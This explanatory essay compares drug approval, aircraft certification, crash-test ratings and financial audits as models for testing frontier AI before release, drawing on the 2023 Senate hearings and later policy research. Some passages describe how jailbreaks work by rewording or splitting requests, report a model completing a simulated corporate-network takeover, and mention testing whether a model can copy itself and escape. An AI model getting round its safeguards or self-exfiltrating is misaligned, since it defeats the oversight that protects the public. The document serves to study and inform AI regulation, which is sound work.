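# Drug trials, aircraft certification, crash tests and financial audits as models for testing frontier AI

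## Frontier models and four kinds of safety check

Companies that build the most capable AI models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and a few governments test them as well. Most of this testing is voluntary. In 2023 some researchers, company heads and legislators argued that it should be mandatory, and proposed modeling it on the checks used for medicines, aircraft, cars and company accounts. These four checks have less in common than the comparisons suggest. For example, a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, while a crash-test laboratory can only publish a bad score. Choosing one of them as a model for AI therefore also means choosing who does the testing and what the tester can do about the result.

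### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. General-purpose means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, whereas a narrow model does a single job, such as ranking search results. The term "frontier" is relative, so a model at the frontier this year will probably be an ordinary one before long, even if the model itself doesn't change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit on AI safety, uses the term this way.

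An older definition, from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, covers highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They said "could" because they wanted rules to apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such an ability. As a rough first filter, they suggested the amount of computation used in training. The definition leaves out narrow tools, even plainly dangerous ones such as a drug-discovery system with which researchers had found over 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, because they thought more targeted law would suit such cases better. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

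A frontier model learns its abilities from data rather than having them programmed line by line. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The adjusted strengths, called weights, are for practical purposes the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, points out that the weights sit in what amounts to a single computer file, so anyone who copies it has the model without paying to train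 it.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then adapts it to the tasks it will perform by training it further on selected examples and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify, such as the right answer to a sum. Another firm may later adapt the model again, for instance by training it on a large collection of radiological images.

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, so developers add other software to make it a product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components. Part of the added software is the harness (they call it scaffolding), which gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can plan a task over many steps and carry it out on a computer. The harness matters a good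 deal in testing, because the same model may fail at a task in a bare chat window but complete it with a browser, a place to keep notes and more computing time. A test score therefore applies to the model, harness and computing time together, and a report that names only the model is incomplete.

Companies also release models in different ways. Many keep the weights private and let customers use the model online, through an app or through an interface on which other firms build products. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the model and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A company that keeps the weights private can continue to change the product after release by training the model further or connecting it to new tools and sources of information.

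### How testers examine a model before release

Pre-deployment testing means tests of a model made before its release to users. Much of it consists of capability evaluations and red-team exercises.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in this field mostly whether it can do something dangerous. For example, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, built a simulated corporate network and set models the task of taking it over. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The institute also uses shorter hacking puzzles, but these test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, solved them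 73% of the time. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the first version that the institute tested completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10.

Those figures measure ability under test conditions. They don't measure how often anyone would try such an attack with the model's help, or how much damage would follow. The rise from 3 to 6 also came between two versions with the same product name, so a claim that "the model" has or has not passed is ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

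In a red-team exercise, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Evaluations usually consist of fixed tasks, whereas red-teamers change their approach as they learn how the model responds. They often target the training and filtering that should make a model refuse harmful requests. Users can sometimes get round these safeguards by rewording a request or breaking it into small steps that look harmless. The most valuable find is a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, uses the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find one as a measure of how good the safeguards are. The institute concluded that safeguards were improving. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the institute also concluded that every system it had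 tested could still be bypassed in some way.

A red team may miss flaws that a model has. Bengio and colleagues note that the outcome depends on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use. Red-teaming should also be kept separate from capability testing, because the two can point in opposite directions. A model may be very good at planning a cyberattack and yet refuse, even under heavy pressure, to help with one. Whether such a model is safe enough to release depends on how far one trusts its refusals, and on whether the weights might leak or the developer plans to publish them.

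The decision to release a frontier model lies mostly with its developer. In 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-deployment tests, that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. That may well have been right each time, but Bengio and colleagues find no established way for anyone to validate, before release, a developer's judgement of how much risk is acceptable. Government testing does not fill this gap. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent tests before and after deployment, whose findings go to companies so that they can strengthen their safeguards. The institute has no legal power to stop a release.

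### Four established checks

Drug approval gives a public authority that power. The maker of a new medicine tests it, first on animals and then on people in a series of clinical trials, and submits the results to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulator's experts then decide whether the evidence of safety and benefit is good enough for the drug's intended use. If they refuse, the maker may not sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests before a firm takes its next step and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take it. They argue that the testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. A firm follows the regulator's rules on how to run a trial because it cannot get to market without results that the regulator accepts.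 It would not have the same reason to comply if it only had to test and report.

Aircraft makers also face a veto. Under type certification, a maker may produce and sell aircraft of a given design once the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved it. The maker has to show that the design meets each item on a list of requirements. Maker and regulator work out the tests together, and these include loading the structure on the ground and flying prototypes in a wide range of conditions. *Certified Safe* groups type certification with drug approval, which is right as far as the veto goes, but the two rely on different kinds of evidence. A drug trial is an experiment on patients, and the regulator weighs the drug's benefits against its harms. Type certification assumes that engineers already understand most of what can go wrong with an aircraft well enough to write it down as requirements.

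In crash-test rating, an outside body puts a car through a fixed set of crashes, scores the result and publishes it, commonly as a number of stars. In the United States, both the federal road-safety agency and an institute funded by insurers do this; Euro NCAP does it in Europe. Cars must also meet separate legal safety standards, but a car that meets them can stay on sale with a poor rating. The pressure to do well comes from buyers and from makers' own wish to avoid being rated far below a rival. The British institute's work on AI is most like this, since it tests from outside, publishes some of what it finds and does not forbid anything. An important difference is that a crash tester can buy the car from a dealer, whereas a body that wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer to give it access.

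Of the four kinds of check, financial audit examines the product least directly. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's agency for communications policy, describes how a company's managers make certified claims about its finances and internal controls, and an independent, qualified professional checks those claims against standards that someone else has written. In the United States, a private body sets the accounting rules, a non-profit board oversees the auditors, and the securities regulator supervises both bodies. The auditor then gives an opinion, and the audited company pays for it. The purpose is to assure investors that they have good information, so a company with a bad product can still pass if its accounts are right.

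The word "audit" has a looser meaning in writing on AI than in finance. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review, carried out internally or by an independent third party, of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. A developer's own staff could therefore audit its model under this definition, whereas a company's own staff cannot supply the independent opinion in a financial audit.

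Suppose a model has completed the simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Under a system like drug approval, the developer would have to run the test to the regulator's specification, and officials would decide whether that success rate is tolerable given the model's benefits and safeguards. Under a system like aircraft certification, the list of requirements would already include a tolerable rate, and the argument would be over whether the developer had shown compliance. A crash-test rating body would run the test itself and publish the score. A financial-style auditor would check whether the developer had run the test it claimed to have run and reported the result correctly, but would not judge whether 6 is too many unless a standard required it.

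"Tested like a drug" and "audited like a bank" are different demands, although people can easily make both at once. To test AI like a drug, a country needs a statute that makes release without permission illegal, an agency whose staff can judge the data and resist pressure to approve, and a definition of what needs permission. Medicines are fairly easy to define for this purpose because, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, the regulated unit is the molecule, even more than the firm. To audit an AI developer like a bank, a country needs written standards for what the developer must claim about itself, a profession of outsiders competent to check those claims, and a body to supervise that profession. NTIA lists suggestions of this kind from the public, including oversight boards that would train AI auditors and settle their conflicts of interest. Such a system does not require the power to stop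 a release. A clean audit also does not mean that a bank is sound. Public supervisors are responsible for checking that, and they have powers that auditors lack. People who hope that audits will keep a dangerous model off the market are probably thinking of what a bank supervisor or a drug regulator does.

The table sets the four checks side by side in their American form.

| Check | Tester | Object tested | Standard | Who pays | Consequence of failure |
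|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | The maker; the regulator reviews the results | A drug for a stated use | Evidence of safety and benefit | The maker, including fees towards the review | The maker may not sell the drug |
| Type certification | The maker; the regulator verifies compliance | An aircraft design | Listed safety requirements | Mainly the maker | No certificate for the design |
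| Crash-test rating | An outside body | A car model | Fixed crash tests and a scoring scale | Taxpayers or insurers | A poor public score; the car stays on sale |
| Financial audit | An independent accountant | Managers' claims about finances and controls | Accounting and auditing standards | The audited company | An unfavourable opinion, on which investors and the securities regulator can act |

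## How the comparisons were used in 2023

The comparison with drug approval predates the AI models that made it popular. In 2016 the American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed, in *An FDA for Algorithms*, banning the sale of certain classes of algorithm without approval from a federal agency modelled on the FDA. He thought that criminal law and lawsuits over harm would be inadequate for the problems algorithms raise. In 2023 US senators discussed much the same idea with the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

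### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held what its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the first in a series of hearings intended to write the rules of AI. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. At the hearing, they and the senators brought up drugs, nuclear reactors, cars, food labels and ladders.

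Altman gave his fullest answer when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records three proposals. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts from outside both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds. The first two proposals resemble drug approval or type certification, and the third is closer to a financial audit.

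Altman did not name a precedent in that answer, but Senator Lindsey Graham offered nuclear power as one. Graham said that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, because a commission governs how it is built and grants the licence. Altman agreed that AI tools should need a licence too. When Senator Peter Welch repeated the comparison near the end of the hearing, Altman called it a great analogy.

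He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and not for what models could do at the time. When Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, he said that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest test, but that he would prefer a test of capability, such as whether a model can change people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as suggesting "licensing or registration", which is a weaker demand, because a firm that only has to register tells the government that it exists and what it is making but doesn't have to pass any test.

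Marcus asked for something like the FDA. He first proposed to Kennedy a safety review before widespread deployment, arguing that somebody should look at a product before it goes to a hundred million people. He later told Hirono that the developer might make a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. Scientifically qualified outsiders would then judge whether it had done enough. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release and have the authority to recall them. Towards the end, he suggested that a firm might release a model to a million or ten million people before expanding further, so that problems would show up early. Drug trials expand in roughly this way, from small groups to larger ones. But Marcus said more than once that he was not an expert on designing agencies,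 and he expected that a good one would need elements of several agencies.

Two other comparisons at the hearing did not involve permission. Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would give models scorecards or "nutrition labels", an idea close to crash-test rating, and mentioned an existing federal test of face-recognition software. Altman and Marcus both liked the idea, but Marcus warned that if a model's training data contained the material on which it is later tested, buyers could learn little from a high score about how it would do on something new. Accurate labels would therefore require developers to reveal much more about their data. Cory Booker pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and argued that it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing about a technology that could change as much as cars did.

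Montgomery disagreed with most of this. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to build on existing agencies. When Graham pressed her on licences, she said some tools might need one. In one respect, her position was closer to drug regulation than Altman's, because the FDA approves a drug for a stated use, whereas Altman proposed to license the model regardless of how people used it.

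### Aircraft, other licensed industries and the September framework

Anthropic's chief executive added aircraft to the list when he testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said its members should think of near-future models as they do cars or airplanes, which are very useful but can be lethal if badly designed or misused. He argued that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing of this kind, but Amodei wanted legislation to require all models to undergo and pass such tests. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

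However, he suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that specialises in measurement and evaluation, rather than an aviation-style regulator. His stated reason was that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", far behind that for aircraft and cars, and that it was hard to find out everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. He therefore asked Congress to fund research on measurement at the same time as it required the tests.

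In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for a tendency to use them, and that outside researchers and auditors should examine models too. They based this mostly on the risks of the models themselves. In July, Anderljung and colleagues noted that licensing is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where firms typically must get permission before starting a risky activity, report to the government and follow safety rules. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities and was possibly too heavy a burden for the systems that existed then.

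By then Blumenthal saw several points of agreement between the parties. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, he includes among them a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, and testing and auditing by objective third parties or, preferably, a new public body. On 7 September he and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, published a framework for a law that would create an independent oversight body. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition, would have to register with it. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework would also let people harmed by AI sue, which Hawley had pressed for in May as an alternative to a new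 agency.

*Certified Safe* later cited Altman, Amodei, Marcus and the framework together as public support for approval regulation. This is fair in that all four wanted someone to be able to withhold permission, but it obscures how little else they agreed on. One had accepted a comparison with nuclear plants, one had mentioned cars and airplanes, and one the FDA, while the framework combined licences, audits, incident reports and lawsuits. Carpenter and Ezell complained in 2024 that the debate over an FDA for AI had so far relied largely on "vague metaphors", which they thought understandable at an early stage but a poor basis for policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe Before Sale*, published in December 2023, was one detailed attempt to do better.

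### The argument behind the comparisons

The reasoning that these proposals share can be set out in four steps:

1. Frontier models can gravely harm people who did not choose the risk.
2. When a product can do that, someone other than its maker checks it.
3. Frontier models share the features that make such checks work.
4. So someone other than the developer should check frontier models in the same way.

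The claim about harm was partly a forecast in 2023. Amodei testified that Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply the harder steps in using biology to cause harm. They found that models could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". More alarmingly, he extrapolated that models might fill in all the missing steps within two or three years without safeguards. One could accept the finding and doubt the forecast. But by 2025, several developers were releasing models for which they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, so the claim no longer rests on extrapolation alone.

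The case for testing frontier AI is stronger than the case for testing most drugs because AI can harm people who did not choose the risk. A patient who takes a medicine bears most of the danger and can refuse it. The victim of a biological attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model, and a warning label would not protect them.

The argument describes existing practice accurately for drugs and aircraft, but only loosely for cars. In the United States, a carmaker itself certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards, and no regulator has to approve it before sale. Amodei's "cars or airplanes" joined two products that American law treats differently, and the regime he described, in which a product must pass tests before release, is the one for airplanes. Even for drugs the practice is fairly recent. Carpenter and Ezell note that the federal law of 1906 allowed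 the government to inspect medicines and remove them from the market but not to veto new therapeutic drugs, and that review before sale came only in the 1930s. Outside checks before sale are therefore a common and perhaps sensible response to dangerous products, but AI is not the only product sold without them.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the analogy. Graham used nuclear power to justify having a check on AI. He argued that Americans already accept licences for dangerous technology, so a licence for AI would not be strange. He did not suggest testing chatbots the way engineers test reactors. Booker used cars to make the same kind of argument, which relies mainly on the claims about harm and existing practice. The only other claim it needs is a modest one, that some outside check, whatever its design, would do more good than harm.

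Marcus went further when he spoke of evaluation like a clinical trial, because he was using the analogy to design the check. That works only if frontier models share the features that make clinical trials informative. Trial results carry over because the patients in the trial are enough like later patients, and because the drug tested is the same one pharmacies dispense. Without those two conditions, a firm could follow every step of the procedure and learn very little. This would be true however dangerous the product was, although greater danger does make a good test more valuable.

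It is easy to confuse the case for some check on AI with the case for a particular kind of check. A supporter of regulation who shows that AI is as dangerous as medicines may conclude that it needs an agency like the FDA, though the danger only establishes that it needs some check. An opponent may conclude that the government should leave developers alone because a model is nothing like a molecule, but that difference shows at most that drug approval is the wrong pattern. Libertarian critics of licensing also argue from cost and feasibility, and those arguments do not depend on this confusion.

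### Six conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell examined the claimed similarity between AI and drugs. They list six conditions that allow approval regulation to work for drugs: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, methods that can measure the risk, testing that the regulator can observe, development that it can observe, and an industry structure and social institutions that support all of these.

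In medicine the product is a molecule, and legal categories determine when a firm has made a new one. It is much harder to say when an AI model counts as new, because further training or a different harness can change what it can do. Regulators can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but it isn't clear when a finding about one version of a model applies to the next.

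Regulators usually know which companies are developing which drugs, because the research is expensive and a company that wants a patent must apply for it. They also know who trains the leading AI models, at least for now. But the company that offers a model to the public may not have trained it, and may lack both the expertise and the access to test it properly.

Drug regulators know from long experience where to look for harm. Many medicines strain the liver, so researchers have standard measures of liver damage and good statistics on how often it occurs. But some of the possible harms from frontier models have never happened, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet put useful probabilities on them. There may be other harms that nobody has thought of.

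A drug company would also struggle to hide its trials. It needs FDA clearance to study a new drug, and hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians commonly take part. An AI developer can run tests on its own computers and may not even document them fully. Governments that are serious about monitoring an industry employ many people to do it. American agencies, for example, had over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA has incomplete information. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

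Selling a new medicine in secret is also difficult, partly because insurers will pay only for recognised products. Training a leading AI model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it, even if the developer doesn't disclose it. But better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed, and developers may work in countries with weaker rules. A drug that fails its trials also usually goes unused and harms no one, whereas someone might steal an unreleased model and run it.

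The last condition depends partly on the number of firms. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may need an industry with few firms, so that the regulator can keep track of them. Altman had similarly told Booker at the May hearing that only a few companies would be able to train the most advanced models, which made them easier to watch closely. Booker had raised the subject because he found such concentration terrifying. Licensing may therefore work best in a concentrated market, which some of its supporters would like to prevent. AI also has no equivalent of doctors, who control how patients get many drugs and answer to their profession for it.

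A failure to meet one of these conditions may not be permanent. Drug law helped create several of them by defining what counts as a new drug and making firms register the drugs they study. A law on AI could similarly define a covered model, require developers to report large training runs and give inspectors access to test records. But Parliament or Congress cannot create a reliable measure of catastrophic risk by passing a law. The comparison looks weakest on this condition, as Amodei had conceded while arguing for mandatory tests.

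Carpenter and Ezell reach a similar judgement. They say the conditions for effective approval regulation of frontier AI may not yet exist. In their view, the two greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and, perhaps more important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They add that this is not "an impossibility result", since better tests, new policies or changes in the industry could make this kind of regulation more suitable. *Certified Safe*, from the same year, is more hopeful, because few firms can afford to train dangerous models and those firms develop them in a fairly standard sequence of steps at which a regulator could require approval. But it also lists reliable experiments among the main things still missing.

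Carpenter and Ezell favour starting with lighter rules, such as registration and the reporting of test results, then learning from them and tightening them as methods improve. Drug regulation developed in roughly this way over most of a century. They acknowledge the risk that with AI, the worst harms could come before regulators have learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

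## Drug approval and the proposals modelled on it

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that AI yet meets the conditions for approval regulation. A British and an American research institute examined the FDA's procedure in more detail to see which parts an AI regulator could use. The institutes disagree about when the regulator should step in during an AI product's development.

### From animal tests to the label

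A company with a new drug first tests it on animals, mainly to see whether it is poisonous. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for drug developers, lists what the application must contain: the animal results, information on how the company makes the drug, detailed plans for the human studies and data from any earlier research on people. A separate ethics board reviews the study plans.

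Trials on people usually have three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, gives typical sizes. Phase I has fewer than 100 participants, most of them healthy, and takes several months to establish a safe dose. Phase II tests whether the drug works and what side effects it has in up to several hundred patients with the disease, and takes up to two years. Phase III does the same with up to 3,000 people over one to four years. Because the number of participants grows in steps, researchers should discover that a drug is badly toxic while only a few dozen people are taking it.

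Each trial has an endpoint, the outcome that the company and the FDA have agreed in advance to judge it by. Some outcomes take years to observe, so a trial may use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can measure before they know whether the cancer will go into remission. The FDA offers advice throughout, including on the design of the large Phase III trials. Companies don't have to take it, and they have wide latitude in designing trials that meet federal standards, but a company that ignores the advice risks the FDA finding its results unconvincing.

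For a long time the FDA normally wanted two successful pivotal trials, the kind that can decide an approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), FDA commissioner Makary and Prasad, another senior official, announced that one would now usually be enough if the company adds confirmatory evidence, such as animal studies or data on similar drugs. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the medical news site AJMC notes that drugs for cancer and rare diseases were already often approved on a single trial. The change therefore matters most for common diseases. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Proposals made in 2023 to copy the FDA were therefore based on a somewhat stricter agency than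 the present one.

After the trials, the company submits a large dossier containing the results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff review it and analyse the data themselves, sometimes contradicting the company's conclusions. They may also inspect the company's records and premises or consult a committee of outside experts. The FDA then approves the drug or refuses and asks for more evidence. The label draws on the trial results, and the FDA uses it to control how the company may market the drug to doctors and the public.

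### How the FDA got its powers

Congress rejected several bills to strengthen drug regulation between 1930 and 1937. Then a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent that nobody had tested, killed more than 100 people, including children. In 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before marketing it.

The next big extension followed thalidomide, a drug that doctors in other countries prescribed to pregnant women for morning sickness. Stein and Dunlop give an estimate of 80,000 miscarriages and infant deaths worldwide, and deformities in 20,000 children. The FDA had refused to approve the drug. In 1962 Congress required companies to provide substantial evidence that a drug is effective as well as safe.

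That was a slightly odd response, since the trouble with thalidomide was its safety, not whether it treated morning sickness. The FDA had also kept it off the American market without the new power. But the refusal greatly improved the agency's reputation, which helped to justify giving it more authority. For the previous 24 years, the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs but had not required proof that safe ones worked.

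Stein and Dunlop conclude that governments should regulate AI before it causes a comparable disaster. The advice is sensible, but the history gives little reason to expect governments to follow it, because Congress had seven years of warning before 1937 and acted only after the deaths.

### Why a veto leads to more and better tests

Without regulation, a firm would stop testing a drug once it expected to profit from selling it. The regulator probably wants stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm would launch a drug it thought 70% likely to work, while the regulator insists on 95%. The firm must then pay for extra trials and run them to the regulator's standards. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval regulation comes from these trials rather than from the regulator's decision.

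The requirement presumably also deters firms from seeking approval for some bad drugs. In one of the mathematical models that Carpenter and Ezell cite, the firm initially knows more about its drug than the regulator does, but both see the results of every trial. A firm that thinks its drug is poor has little reason to spend years on trials that will probably confirm it.

Drug companies also behave well because they will need the FDA's approval again. Patents make the newest drugs the most profitable, so even a rich company depends on continued approvals. A good reputation with the FDA can improve a drug's chances of approval and shorten the wait. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies have no such reason to comply with the law, because they can budget for fines.

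This part of the theory would probably apply quite well to AI. Leading developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, and a model soon loses its value when rivals overtake it, so the threat of delaying the next release would matter to them. The part about the higher bar is more doubtful. A refusal would hurt an AI developer less than a drug company, because the developer can still use the model for its own work. More importantly, the regulator needs a bar and a way to tell whether a model has cleared it.

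### What *Safe before sale* would copy

Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature on the FDA. They compared its procedure with the oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build products. They mainly compared these models with the riskiest class of medical devices, particularly software. The procedure for such devices differs slightly from the one for drugs but has the same sequence of tests and approvals. They judged foundation models to be at least as complex as these devices, and more novel.

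Stein and Dunlop's proposals start before a model exists. Just as device makers can consult the FDA while a product is still an idea, AI developers would have to notify a regulator of large training runs in advance and document the data they use. The FDA also uses a unique identifier for each device, which helps it trace the cause of faults. They suggest a similar register of advanced computer chips, so that a regulator could spot unreported large training runs.

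During development, a model would have to meet a threshold on a test before release, much as a drug has to meet an endpoint in a trial. Independent auditors would supply much of the evidence. Where no good test exists yet, Stein and Dunlop would copy the small early drug trials, releasing the model to a limited group under controlled conditions or only to vetted researchers. Developers would also have to tell the regulator what their own red teams had found, much as drug companies must report harmful side effects.

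The main approval would come just before general release, when the developer would submit all this material and have to show that the model was safe. Risky applications in medicine and other sensitive fields would also need approval from those fields' regulators. After release, developers would report incidents and have to restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

It is hard to decide what the developer would have to show. Stein and Dunlop accept that methods for estimating the risks of foundation models are poor or do not exist. Like Carpenter and Ezell, they would start with light demands and tighten them later. The regulator would at first ask for openness and whatever exploratory evidence the developer can provide, then set firm thresholds as standards emerge.

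This seems a reasonable way to train a regulator, but in the early years approval would be a much weaker check than it is for drugs. A drug company tests more because it knows that weak evidence will fail, while an AI developer whose regulator has no threshold knows only that it has to hand over documents. The regulator would also find it hard to justify refusing a model if it could not name the standard the model had missed. It might therefore approve almost everything, or refuse models on grounds developers could not have predicted.

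### Information as a product of regulation

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group that is often critical of the technology industry, consulted experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It most admires the information that FDA regulation produces. Before the FDA existed, drug makers revealed little, and people knew little about how drugs worked. Once companies needed evidence to enter the market, they paid for the research, and other scientists and doctors could learn from it. Since 2007 the law has also required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals.

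The public sees much less than the FDA does. According to Stein and Dunlop, the agency can obtain clinical data and in some cases a company's internal emails, but after approval it publishes only a summary of safety and effectiveness. The AI Now Institute thinks that requiring AI companies to keep and provide records like those for drugs would greatly improve on current practice. It contrasts this with red-teaming, in which a company chooses its own tests and looks only for weaknesses, so outsiders learn little about how well the product works. Outsiders learn more now than they did in 2024, because Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some results of its own tests.

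A government could require developers to report their test results even if it had no power to block a release. The White House did this in 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests. But a reporting rule mostly collects information that companies already have, whereas the FDA's veto gets them to produce more. Getting the same information without a veto is therefore harder than the AI Now Institute's emphasis on records might suggest.

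The institute also thinks that FDA-style review suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular job, but it may be impossible to list in advance everything that could go wrong with a general model. For general models, the institute suggests looking instead at how financial regulators deal with risks to the whole financial system. Stein and Dunlop would place their main approval at the general model, where the AI Now Institute thinks this kind of review works worst.

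Stein and Dunlop are partly thinking of different harms from the AI Now Institute. Whether a hiring tool makes unfair decisions depends on how an employer uses it, so a regulator can best examine that in the application. Help with a biological weapon comes from the model itself. If regulators waited for someone to build an application, a would-be attacker could already be using the model. For the most severe risks, Stein and Dunlop seem to have the stronger argument for checking the model itself, though the AI Now Institute is right that good evidence is harder to get at that stage.

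### What benefit would a general model have to prove?

The FDA can approve a drug that causes harm if the benefits outweigh it. Patients with cancer may accept a treatment that makes them very ill, but the agency would not approve the same drug for headaches. It can make this judgement because trials measure the benefit and the harm in the same group of patients. The AI Now Institute says that policymakers working on AI have concentrated on harm, and that there is no agreement on what counts as efficacy. It argues that without evidence of the benefits, nobody can say whether they outweigh the risks.

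This works well as a criticism of narrow products, because a product with a stated purpose can be tested against an endpoint. An employer could reasonably ask whether a hiring tool picks better workers than its managers did, and some tools would probably fail. Stein and Dunlop use the invented example of software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to take blood. Its developers test it at 15 sites with 50 patients each and aim to show 98% accuracy and shorter waiting times.

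A general-purpose model has no such job, and its makers are much less likely to make specific claims that someone could test. A regulator could accept scores on standard coding or mathematics tests, but these are surrogate endpoints at best. They resemble the shrinking tumour, but without research showing how closely better scores correlate with real benefits to users. The regulator could instead demand proof for each use, but it would then be approving applications rather than the model itself. Or it could try to add up the benefits to society, but millions of people use these models for thousands of purposes, and no trial could compare their society with a similar one that had no access.

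It is also unclear who would have to benefit. In medicine, the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit too. But a bank might prove that a model saves its staff hours of work on loan applications, which does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly turns down. The AI Now Institute stresses that buyers of AI systems often use them on other people.

A test that shows an AI model is useful could also show that it is dangerous. A stronger drug may have worse side effects, but these are usually distinct from the cure. A model that can take over a simulated corporate network would be valuable both to a company testing its defences and to a criminal, so a better result on this test of efficacy would also be a worse result for safety.

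One response is to drop the efficacy requirement and limit risk alone, as the 1938 law did for drugs. Sam Altman proposed a limit of this kind to the Senate, with a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape. Such a limit would be enough for models that were certain to cause a catastrophe, since no benefit could justify releasing them. But a regulator would usually face a small and uncertain chance of catastrophe, and how small that chance must be to be acceptable depends partly on what people would lose without the model. The regulator would therefore still have to consider benefit when setting the limit.

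A more modest approach would be to ask what a new model adds to those already on sale, both for ordinary users and for attackers. A regulator could at least give the old and new models the same tasks. The FDA makes a similar comparison for many medical devices, which can go through a faster procedure if they resemble one it has already cleared. Stein and Dunlop report that this has led to "predicate creep", in which each device is close to the last but, after several generations, the devices have drifted away from the use the FDA originally approved. Frontier models could become dangerous in the same way, with no single release looking much riskier than the one before.

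## Defining the product and its intended use

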